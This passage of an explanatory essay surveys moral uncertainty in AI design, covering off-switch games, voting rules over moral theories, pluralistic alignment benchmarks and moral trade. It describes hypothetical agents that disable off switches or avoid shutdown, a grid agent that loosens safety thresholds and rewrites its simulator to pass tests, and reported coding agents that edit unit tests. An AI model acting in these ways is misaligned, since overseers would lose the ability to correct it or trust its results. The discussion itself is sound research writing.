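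The bargain gets worse as their credence falls. At 1 per cent, the robot spends only 0.045 units on beauty. If beauty matters, the result is worth about −0.11, slightly worse than doing nothing.

The protection also depends on the logarithms. Suppose instead that each unit of health or knowledge always adds 1, and that each unit of beauty adds 8 if beauty matters at all. At a credence of 10 per cent, a unit of beauty has an expected value of 0.8, so the robot again cuts beauty to 0.01. If beauty matters, this lowers the total value from 10 to about 9.07. If a unit of beauty could add 12, the robot would spend almost everything on beauty and cut health and knowledge to the minimum. Doubt therefore does little to moderate someone who divides her credence among theories that count every extra unit equally, as total utilitarianism does with welfare.

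A value that nobody has thought of gets no protection. If beauty isn't among the robot's hypotheses, its credence that beauty matters is 0, and under the usual rules of probability no evidence can raise it.

### Other faults in an objective

Leaving out a good is only one way to get an objective wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers any fixed objective that evaluates outcomes rather than actions. It imagines a coding agent that manages the software for an electricity grid and scores well if there are few outages and its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent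 that acted at random would be much safer, since it would struggle even to get its code accepted.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, designers can make such an objective safe for a very capable agent only by supplying a great deal of information about what they want. The amount depends on figures that nobody knows. Suppose that, on a scale with a maximum of 1, maximising an arbitrary objective would be worth about 0.01, allowing for variation, and anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe. If even a capable agent has, on average, at most a one in a billion chance of bringing about any particular outcome, the designers need to supply at least 2.3 billion bits. A person choosing between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the designers would need billions of such choices, even though the data would fit on a phone.

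The proof assumes that knowing the value of one group of similar outcomes doesn't help predict the value of any other. But human preferences are more regular. Someone who learns that people dislike blackouts can guess that they dislike floods too, so designers may need much less information in practice than the theorem implies.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, even when designers can supply very little information, there is some objective for which limited optimisation is better than none. The robot with three goods likewise helps until it runs out of unspent units. But its score keeps rising after that, so the designers can't tell from the score when to stop it.

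There is already small-scale evidence of systems pursuing a score in ways that defeat its purpose. Marklund and colleagues cite 2026 research by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues on coding agents that modified unit tests, short programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark results. An agent that rewrites the tests can score highly without writing working code. Most known examples of this behaviour have been harmless, and designers can usually correct a fault once they notice it. Developers also tend to stop training a system before they deploy it, and it is unclear how far a deployed system behaves as if it were still maximising an objective.

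### When people maximise

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made a similar argument about people. He was writing about effective altruism, a movement that William MacAskill has described as using evidence and reason to benefit others as much as possible. Michael Nielsen points out that this description is inherently maximising, although many effective altruists back away from that part of it.

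Karnofsky argued that anyone who maximises one thing will tend to sacrifice everything else to it, which is dangerous unless they are very sure they have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists can't be sure, because they disagree about what is good and have no reliable way to measure it. He thought most of them avoided the danger, but he credited their moderation and good judgement rather than the movement's ideas.

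Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Karnofsky said afterwards that he had become more worried about maximisation and would now write less reassuringly about avoiding its dangers. A single case is weak evidence, since people also commit fraud for reasons unrelated to maximising the good.

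A consequentialist can reply that her theory usually favours keeping promises and obeying the law over constantly calculating consequences. This is a convincing reason not to commit fraud. It helps less if she is wrong about what is good, because she chooses her rules for their effects on the good as she understands it. If her theory omits beauty, her rules will protect beauty only where that serves something else she values.

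She could also adopt side-constraints, which are limits she will not cross whatever the expected benefit. These can protect values outside her theory, but only if she keeps to them even when she calculates that an exception would do more good. She has some reason to distrust such calculations. *Managing risks while trying to do good* observes that even sincere altruists want status, and that people often give it for good intentions before the consequences are known. An altruist may therefore overestimate the benefits of a project that would make her admired.

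Another reply is to build humility into the theory by giving some credence to other accounts of the good. This works well when each extra unit of a good matters less than the last, as in the example with three goods. Side-constraints are still useful, because a rule against deceiving or coercing people may protect things they value that the altruist has never considered.

### A machine that is unsure of its objective

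In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. Such a machine starts out unsure what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. Russell thinks this design would make machines more deferential. He also expects designers to find it increasingly difficult to specify objectives completely and correctly.

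The machine is morally uncertain only in a narrow sense. It may be unsure what people want, but it assumes that satisfying their preferences is what matters. A hedonist or a Kantian would reject that assumption.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why a machine that is uncertain what a person wants might accept correction. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose it thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working, since she will press it only if the action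 is bad for her.

This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting immediately is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. But if the person makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 9.4, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, waiting is better than acting only while the robot is more likely to be wrong than the person.

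Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot sometimes shouldn't let a person switch it off. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn that making a robot more doubtful than its evidence warrants would make it less useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) confirm that a robot must be uncertain about people's preferences to have a reason to leave the switch alone. In their model, people tell the robot some of their preferences but can't always distinguish between similar options. They extend the model to people who find some options incomparable.

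Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could also disable its off switch, learn what people want in some other way and then decide for itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raise a related objection, which they call the problem of *fully updated deference*. They argue that a machine has no further reason to defer to people once it has learned everything it can from them. Russell's supporters can answer that a machine that really knows what people want doesn't need correcting.

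That answer fails if the machine has learned the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would have a reason to ask people about colours but none to heed their objections to the paperclips.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a small programming error could have the same effect in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it evaluate the −50 as +54, so it takes the risky action and ignores instructions to shut down. The result is −50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers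 the expected value by 2.5. Since no robot can gain more than 2, people would do better without the robots.

Carey concludes that doubt alone would ensure correction only if a machine were uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, which would require an intractable amount of calculation. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown instructions, the expected value rises to 0.9. The instruction then works like a side-constraint, whatever the robot's estimate of the good. But in another version of the example, the faulty robot can avoid situations where people can give the instruction, and the expected value is negative again.

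## AI systems designed for several moral views

The robot in the off-switch game serves one person. A robot that serves many people, or whose designers disagree about ethics, also needs a way to act when moral views conflict. Researchers have built some of the rules for moral uncertainty into small programs. Others have studied how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, handle moral disagreement.

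### Two voting rules on a small grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents on versions of the trolley problem set on a small grid. A runaway trolley heads towards several people, and the agent can step on a switch that diverts it towards one person. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a deontological theory counts only the harm the agent causes and so favours doing nothing. The designers fix the credence in each theory.

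Their first rule, Nash voting (which is different from Nash bargaining), gives each theory the same budget of votes, weighted by the theory's credence. A separate learning program for each theory spends the votes to get the best result for that theory. When there was only one choice to make, the programs had no reason to save votes, so the theory with more credence always won, however many people were in danger. The stakes began to matter when each run contained two trolley problems and the programs didn't know how serious the second would be.

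Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing:

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | minus the number of people hit |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a tolerable second choice on both theories when many people are in danger, but the agent almost never chose it.

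The second rule, variance voting, uses variance normalisation, which ignores stakes in a single choice between two options. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by averaging each theory's variance over all the situations the agent encounters. Suppose the trolley threatens two people in half the cases and ten in the other half. The agent then diverts it from the ten if its credence in utilitarianism is above 42 per cent, but from the two only if that credence is above 86 per cent. Variance voting also chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close.

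But an option that nobody wants can distort variance voting, just as the rat research distorted Abdullah's choice of grant. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. This increases the spread of the utilitarian scores much more, so the rule shrinks all the other differences between them. In the example with two or ten people, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from the ten rises from 42 to 78 per cent. The designers could delete the doomsday action here, but Ecoffet and Lehman found no obvious way to extend this solution to more complex cases. The problem matters outside the grid because a capable robot nearly always has some terrible action available to it.

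The programmers also supplied every moral score, so their agents never had to recognise that someone was being harmed. Recognising harm would be much of the difficulty for a robot in a hospital or on a road.

### How ordinary training combines people's preferences

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, a program learns a score that predicts their choices, and the developers train the model to produce responses that score highly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when people disagree and the program has no data on who made each comparison, the learned score ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count here is the average probability that people prefer it to an alternative.

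They give the example of a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes, and three responses are worth the following amounts to each group:

| | High income | Low income | Average value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
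| Advice on essays | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Advice on campus life | 9 | 0 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| Information about the grant | 8 | 100 | 26.4 | 0.2 |

The information about the grant has by far the highest average value but the lowest Borda score. Developers who have never considered voting rules may therefore be using one that ignores how much is at stake for each person. The Borda count also gives people who provide feedback a reason to misreport their preferences, for instance by ranking the main rival of their favourite response last.

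The theorem assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, so it describes real training only approximately. As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected where the two aims conflicted. When they also penalised responses with a wide range of scores, the program was much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

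### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could reflect many views. Suppose a user asks whether to tell a dying relative the truth about his illness.

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable.
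- A *steerable* model answers from whatever perspective the user specifies, such as Kantian ethics.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If 70 per cent of Canadians would tell the truth, so would 70 per cent of its answers.

If a model presents a range of reasonable answers, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a generous definition can make a weak view look as well supported as a strong one. Designers of a steerable model have to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as "conservative" can produce a stereotype. For a distributional model, they have to choose a reference population, and the model will repeat harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them.

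These approaches also suit different tasks. An adviser can describe several options and let the user choose, but an agent handling a payment must either send it or withhold it. Steering and sampling would each produce a decision. Sampling resembles the lottery that Kaczmarek and colleagues use as a starting point for bargaining, except that the probabilities come from public opinion rather than anyone's credences.

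Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether training makes models less representative. They measured the distance between models' and people's answers to multiple-choice survey questions, where 0 means the two sets of answers are distributed identically. Google's Gemma model was 0.36 from the American public before it was trained to follow instructions and human preferences, and 0.52 afterward. The larger of two Llama 2 models went from 0.37 to 0.53. Even before this training, both models were further from Americans than Japanese people are, at 0.26.

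Almost every comparison went the same way, though GPT-3 moved closer to people on a personality questionnaire. These are old models, and Sorensen and colleagues present the results as initial support for their hypothesis. Matching a population also isn't always desirable, since a model would improve if it stopped endorsing cruelty, even if that made it less representative of public opinion.

### How many views do models cover?

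Researchers have since developed tests that use longer answers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two of them. OvertonBench uses human judgements to measure how many of the relevant viewpoints a response represents. PluralEval extracts opinions from real online discussions, groups similar ones, and has a model judge which groups of opinions a response expresses.

Scoring a model only on how well it covers different views could reward it for adding positions that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends also checking that people support the views or regard them as defensible. The result still depends on whom the researchers ask. The survey also recommends checking automated judges against human judges, especially on perspectives that the automated judges rarely encounter.

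*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that models covering more viewpoints on OvertonBench tended to be somewhat less politically neutral. The correlation is moderate and comes from one benchmark, but it suggests that a pluralistic model need not be bland, and that a cautious, centrist answer is a poor substitute for describing what people actually think.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's *POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would argue for. Most models leaned left and liberal by default. Most would also argue for more extreme versions of that position, but would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions or for ones that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. Meta's Llama models covered more positions with each version from 2 to 4, reaching up to half of the possible range. Newer models may behave differently.

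Developers can train a model directly to give several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a single small model. An earlier system instead combined a main model with several models trained on particular communities, then used another model to merge their answers.

All these tests examine what a model writes, which may not show how it reached its answer. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that in one area of organisational decision-making, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's own way of deciding. Two models can therefore agree on the cases in a test for different reasons and disagree on the next case. Maria and Daniel likewise have different reasons when they both vote for programme B.

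### Building moral reasoning into a system

Szabo and Modgil illustrate their method of adjusting credences with a firefighting robot in a hospital under military blockade. The robot can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of scarce insulin that many diabetics may need. Its initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty to rescue people in immediate danger. But it has little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil give its utilitarian evaluation of saving the insulin a reliability of 0.1. One of their formulas multiplies each credence by the reliability of that theory's evaluation, which gives 0.06 and 0.40, or 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. Another takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability, which gives 0.20 and 0.80 after rescaling.

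The robot rescues the patient with either formula, but it would also have done so at the original credences. Szabo and Modgil score the insulin at 1 on utilitarianism and the patient at 3 on the duty to rescue, which gives the patient a weighted score of 1.2 and the insulin 0.6. A utilitarian can also allow for an unreliable forecast by reducing the number of lives she expects the insulin to save. If the robot does this and lowers its credence in utilitarianism too, it counts the same doubt twice.

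The method is more plausible when a rule fits a situation badly. Szabo and Modgil discuss a park's ban on vehicles, written by people who never considered that an ambulance might need to collect an injured person. A robot could reasonably give such a rule less weight in an emergency.

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects to starting from credences or scores. He thinks conflicting moral positions can be acceptable in the same case, and that a system should compare arguments before it assigns weights. In his example, a care robot looks after a man with severe cognitive impairment who is endangering himself and others by resisting essential treatment. Sedation would reduce the danger, but respect for his autonomy and dignity counts against it. The robot gives him the minimum dose of sedative, guides him gently and reassures him.

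Yaacov argues that a system with fixed weights could miss such an answer, because further reasoning may change its understanding of the situation. In his design, a universal moral threshold excludes some arguments, and local values can influence the weights within that limit. The slow, deliberating system would also train a faster one for urgent decisions. But the proposal is conceptual, and Yaacov worked out the robot's sensible answer himself.

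*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler way to make an agent consider other people. It adds each person's expected well-being to the agent's reward, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" for that person. In a small example, Alice loses 20 points whenever someone walks through her flowers. An agent that ignores Alice takes the short path through her garden. If her coefficient is 1, the agent walks around the garden. If it is 10, the agent gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which also forces Bob to take the longer path. The designers have to choose the coefficients, so they still have to compare one person's stakes with another's.

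### Moral reasoning in six languages

A steerable model should be able to reason from views that are uncommon in English. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MET* with 1,852 situations in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. A model adapted the English situations to local conditions and native speakers corrected them, for example by replacing Amazon with a Korean technology company. Each question describes a character's values and asks whether an action is acceptable from that character's perspective. The answer, which can be yes, no or ambiguous, follows from the character's priorities, so the researchers don't have to decide who is right.

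The researchers gave three small models a list of 37 moral theories, values and ways of reasoning. The models selected the relevant ones and used them to reason in the user's language. Averaged over three sets of questions, this prompting alone raised one model's score by 0.8 points out of 100 and lowered the other two by 0.5 and 3.5. The researchers then trained each model on examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct answers. On the six-language test, the trained models scored 3.7 points higher on average than the originals.

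The smallest Qwen model improved modestly, from 58.8 to 62.8, and still scored about ten points lower in Korean, Hindi and Malay than in English, Chinese and Spanish. The training also made one model more likely to answer yes or no on a separate English test that included ambiguous cases, and its score on that test fell from 40 to 35. Training a model to reach correct moral verdicts can therefore make it less likely to label a case as unclear.

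### What developers say they want

Some developers publish the principles they want their models to follow. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to approach moral questions as humbly as it would open empirical questions, and to spread its confidence over different ethical views instead of adopting a fixed framework. Anthropic combines this with a strong presumption in favour of conventional behaviour and a few absolute prohibitions that work like side-constraints, including one on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. On controversial political topics, Claude should normally give balanced information and withhold its opinions.

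The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec focus more on how an answer should treat competing views. A model should describe the significant positions fairly and usually avoid taking sides on moral questions. But it should say clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

Neither company specifies credences or a formula for combining theories. These documents are good evidence of what the companies intend, but only tests can show how the models behave.

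### Consistency in three dilemmas

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as agents in three dilemmas. In the first, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has been told to wait for legal review. In the second, the agent can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer asks about a financial company's data policies, and the company would prefer that the agent send a link rather than answer directly.

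The researchers didn't assume that either choice was correct. Instead, they checked four conditions that they think any coherent policy should meet:

- *Stability*: rewording the situation doesn't change the decision.
- *Monotonicity*: as the stakes rise, the agent doesn't switch back and forth.
- *Decisiveness*: the agent doesn't choose each option about half the time.
- *Pareto viability*: when everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the agent chooses it.

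Each dilemma had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and the researchers ran each combination 100 times. They added 1,000 runs per dilemma in which new information settled what the agent should do, for a total of 10,500 runs per model.

No model met all four conditions in all three dilemmas. Rewording a dilemma changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an option by as much as 99 percentage points, and the largest change exceeded 50 points for eight of the nine models. Success in one dilemma didn't carry over to others. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policies.

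The models did respond sensibly to some moral differences. Averaged over the wordings, Claude recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs when it cost very little and in 2 per cent when it would have taken half the customer's pension. On the data policies, Claude almost always answered directly, even after the legal team had reported errors in its documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 was inconsistent on that dilemma until new information settled it, after which it always chose correctly.

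Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment cannot currently apply to such agents in a meaningful way. That conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. They acknowledge that three scripted dilemmas are a small sample, and that the models may have a consistent policy that the wording obscures. They also didn't test the different wordings on people, whose moral judgements can change with wording too.

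The decisiveness condition is also less neutral than it looks. A distributionally pluralistic model of an evenly divided population would choose each option half the time and score 0 for decisiveness. A follower of Raz might think it reasonable to pick either option when neither is better. But neither defence of indecision explains why a change in wording should reverse the choice.

### Evasiveness and unpredictability

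Critics of pluralistic AI worry that a model that balances all views won't give people a useful answer. This can happen when, for example, someone has to decide tonight what to tell her dying relative and gets only a list of philosophical positions, although a direct answer isn't always better.

Bao, Huang and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) that common tests do not distinguish evasion from justified caution. Suppose a cybersecurity expert asks a model for code that finds weaknesses in a system. The model could sensibly ask whether she has permission to test that system, but an evaluator who sees only one reply may mark the question as unhelpful. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts in which values conflicted, people reasonably disagreed or important information was missing. Four models handled the difficulty properly in only 13.7 per cent of 364 responses, or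 27.2 per cent counting partial successes. Some failed responses looked safely cautious, and others gave a mainstream view as if nobody disagreed. The prompts were synthetic and the test was a pilot, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary conversations.

Unpredictability is the more serious worry for agents, because a user can ignore a vague answer more easily than she can reverse a payment. However, Libert and colleagues didn't compare pluralistic models with models committed to one theory, so their results don't show that pluralism causes unpredictability. Once Ecoffet and Lehman's program has learned its scores, variance voting makes the same choice whenever the situation and credences are the same, so a designer can give a program several moral theories and still know in advance how it will weigh them.

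Making an agent more consistent may also make it less flexible. Libert and colleagues warn that training models to do well on their test might produce rigid rule-followers, because holding one firm preference is an easy way to score well. A care robot that always sedated patients like Mr Johnson would be predictable, but it would never discover that a smaller dose and some reassurance were enough.

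## How much is lost if no single theory steers the future?

Ann can think the rota she shares with Ben and Clara is fair and still regret its results. On theory 1, programme A scores 10 and programme C scores 0, so a rota that funds A one year in three averages 3.3 a year. Someone who believes in one theory can make the same complaint about the whole future. She may grant that a tolerant world would be decent and peaceful but object that it would miss out on most of the value available.

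### A small target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make this complaint precise. They give human extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and use von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of comparing gambles to set the values in between. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that harms nobody else, with no war and little animal suffering. Many people would choose this world over a coin toss between the best future and extinction, so they must think it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it is, because such a world could contain an enormous moral error while its inhabitants remain perfectly content.

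A future that seems good to most people could still lack much of the value it might have had, according to some moral theories. A total utilitarian, for example, might say that it has far too few people, a loss that is easy to overlook because the missing people never exist to object. Its citizens might own digital minds and treat them as software, which would be a serious wrong if those minds matter morally. If they gave those minds the vote instead, the minds could soon outnumber humans and take political control, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. A hedonist might want to fill the world with beings in constant bliss, while someone who also values knowledge and friendship would find that future almost worthless. Some environmentalists would keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, which other people would consider a waste.

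Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth averages 0.74, but its value is about 0.07 (0.9⁴ × 0.1). If the five factors are independent and every score is equally likely, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48.

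The model is an illustration, and its results depend on its assumptions. A society wise enough to get one factor right may be more likely to get the others right too, which would make good futures more common. On the other hand, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that even a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one needn't be barren.

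### Which theories make the target small

The argument applies only to theories that rank every pair of prospects and satisfy the other axioms of expected utility. Someone who agrees with Raz that some options are incomparable may be unable to say what fraction of the possible value a future achieves. Deontologists can use the argument if they also rank outcomes in this way.

The target is smallest on *linear* theories, on which twice the resources can produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the usual example. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear theory a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Settling all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either if the best use of matter and energy is far better than most other uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this, partly because the best experiences seem so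 much better than ordinary ones. They cite a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but this is weak evidence about what minds very different from ours could experience.

Putting an upper limit on value does little to avoid this result if the limit applies to the whole universe. The universe may contain countless alien civilisations, so humanity's contribution would cover only a tiny stretch of the value curve, and a short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight.

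If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, the result depends on how the theory combines good and bad. Suppose n happy star systems are worth n/(n + 1), so one is worth 0.5, and n miserable systems have the same value with a minus sign. Humanity settles a trillion systems, all happy except one. If the theory limits good and bad separately, the total value is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With two miserable systems, it falls to about 0.33. If the theory instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, the total is still almost 1 in both cases.

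This last kind of theory is easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. It implies that a trillion happy systems and a trillion miserable ones would be worth 0, and that one more happy system would raise the total to 0.5. Linear theories also have strange implications, such as that a 0.001 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. So anyone who relies on intuitions about strange cases has reason to doubt both kinds of theory.

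She might divide her credence equally among a linear theory, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two theories with limits, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is 0.53, which makes it mostly great. But this average treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally large on all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption because it would have cut the linear theory's weight in ordinary decisions to less than a billionth when astronomers learned, starting in the 1920s, that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. They think better methods give linear theories more influence, and tentatively conclude that the target is small for an uncertain person as well.

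### Moral trade

People with different theories can recover some of the loss by making deals. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) compares this to two children swapping packed lunches because each prefers the other's. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, also called *Moral trade*, gives the example of Greg, who cares about animals and agrees to give 1 per cent of his income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian, a deal that both think makes the world better.

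Suppose Hana values only bliss, Wim values only wisdom, and each controls half of all resources. Both theories are linear, meaning that value is proportional to the resources spent on it, so if each spends their half on their own goal, each achieves 50% of what sole control would bring. But they could instead create people who are both blissful and wise. If a unit of resources spent this way produces 90% as much bliss as a unit spent on bliss alone, and 90% as much wisdom as a unit spent on wisdom alone, then spending everything this way gives each of them 90% of what sole control would bring.

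A small minority can gain even more in proportion. If Hana controls only a tenth of the resources and the two act separately, she gets 0.1 and Wim gets 0.9. If they instead agree to put half the resources into the mixed use and half into wisdom, Hana gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Wim gets 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95.

In their sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some trades to be even better. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave all other galaxies to the minority. Both groups would then get nearly everything they want.

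But sometimes no good mixed use exists. If the best one were worth only 0.4 on each theory, Hana and Wim would do better to divide the resources. People with similar values can have the least to trade. Two people who both care most about worship, but of different gods, may gain less from a deal with each other than from a deal with an environmentalist. Forethought thinks linear theories will usually have little to offer each other, because each theory's best use of resources is likely to be very specific. A linear theory would then achieve about as much as its followers' initial share allows. As a rough guess, altruists might be ten times as common among people with linear aims as in the whole population. If 1 per cent of all people are altruists, about a tenth of those with linear aims would be, and these altruists may not agree with one another.

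Hana and Wim also have to keep their agreement. If Hana secretly puts her own half into pure bliss, she gets 0.5 from it and another 0.45 from Wim's half. When each starts with half the resources, the possible results are:

| | Wim keeps the deal | Wim breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hana keeps the deal | 0.90 each | Hana 0.45, Wim 0.95 |
| Hana breaks it | Hana 0.95, Wim 0.45 | 0.50 each |

Each gains 0.05 by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, so both will probably end up with 0.5 unless they have some way to bind themselves to it. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts practically unbreakable and find many trades that people would miss.

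Even if they can't trade, Hana has less reason to fight for control than her complaint suggests. While she and Wim are evenly matched, both do better by sharing than by fighting, like the two groups that each held half of a territory. Only someone who expects to win, and believes she is permitted to use force, loses value by sharing.

### Threats

Wim could also gain by threatening to do what Hana abhors. Without a threat, each would get 0.5. Suppose that by using 5 per cent of all resources, Wim can create enough suffering to lower the value of the future by 0.5 on Hana's theory. He threatens to do so unless she hands over 30 per cent of all resources. If she agrees, she gets 0.2 and he gets 0.8. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she gets 0 and he gets 0.45.

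Carrying out the threat would leave Wim worse off, so Hana might not believe him. But if he can make binding trades, he may also be able to make binding threats. A society that wants the benefits of unbreakable contracts therefore has to prevent people from using them for extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought are not confident that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably did this, or that it would last. They say they haven't studied threats closely. There is little public research on threats, partly because writing about them may encourage people to make them.

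Their conclusions about whether trade would lead to a mostly great future depend on which theory of the good is correct:

| Kind of theory | If people carry out some threats | If society prevents threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, good and bad combined first, bad not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, good and bad combined first, bad much weightier | Unlikely | Much more hopeful |
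| Upper limit, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Much more hopeful |
| No upper limit | Uncertain at best | Unlikely unless the theory combines well with others |

One proposal is to try hard to prevent threats, even if doing so has some downsides, and to give a small share of resources to theories that are easy to satisfy. That share could achieve nearly everything those theories value while taking little from the others. But trade can't help a theory that nobody with power accepts, and a majority could ban what a minority values most.

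In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential value. The arguments about trade and agreement persuaded him to raise this estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent, a figure based on judgement rather than calculation. He therefore thinks compromise would recover some of the lost value, but that most of it would still be lost.

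### Markets and elections instead of a plan

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, think that people who worry about narrow targets pay too little attention to institutions. They compare these people to Marx, who saw that industrial capitalism pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, and concluded that society would have to replace it. He didn't foresee the welfare state or the new kinds of work that economic growth would create, and nobody had planned these solutions. Goldstein and Salib expect markets, with democratic governments correcting their failures, to keep producing such solutions even after AI has transformed the economy and people have settled space.

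Goldstein and Salib first argue that markets bring out information a planner would lack. People often can't say what they want or how much they want it, but they reveal it when they choose between goods at different prices. A central planner with a superhuman AI could process more data than any market, but much of the data wouldn't exist until people made those choices. Second, under ideal conditions a competitive market is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses, so even a perfect planner couldn't improve on it for everyone. Real markets suffer from monopolies, pollution and the cost of making deals, but Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make deals cheaper and laws to deal with much of the rest. Third, competition rewards firms that find better ways of doing things.

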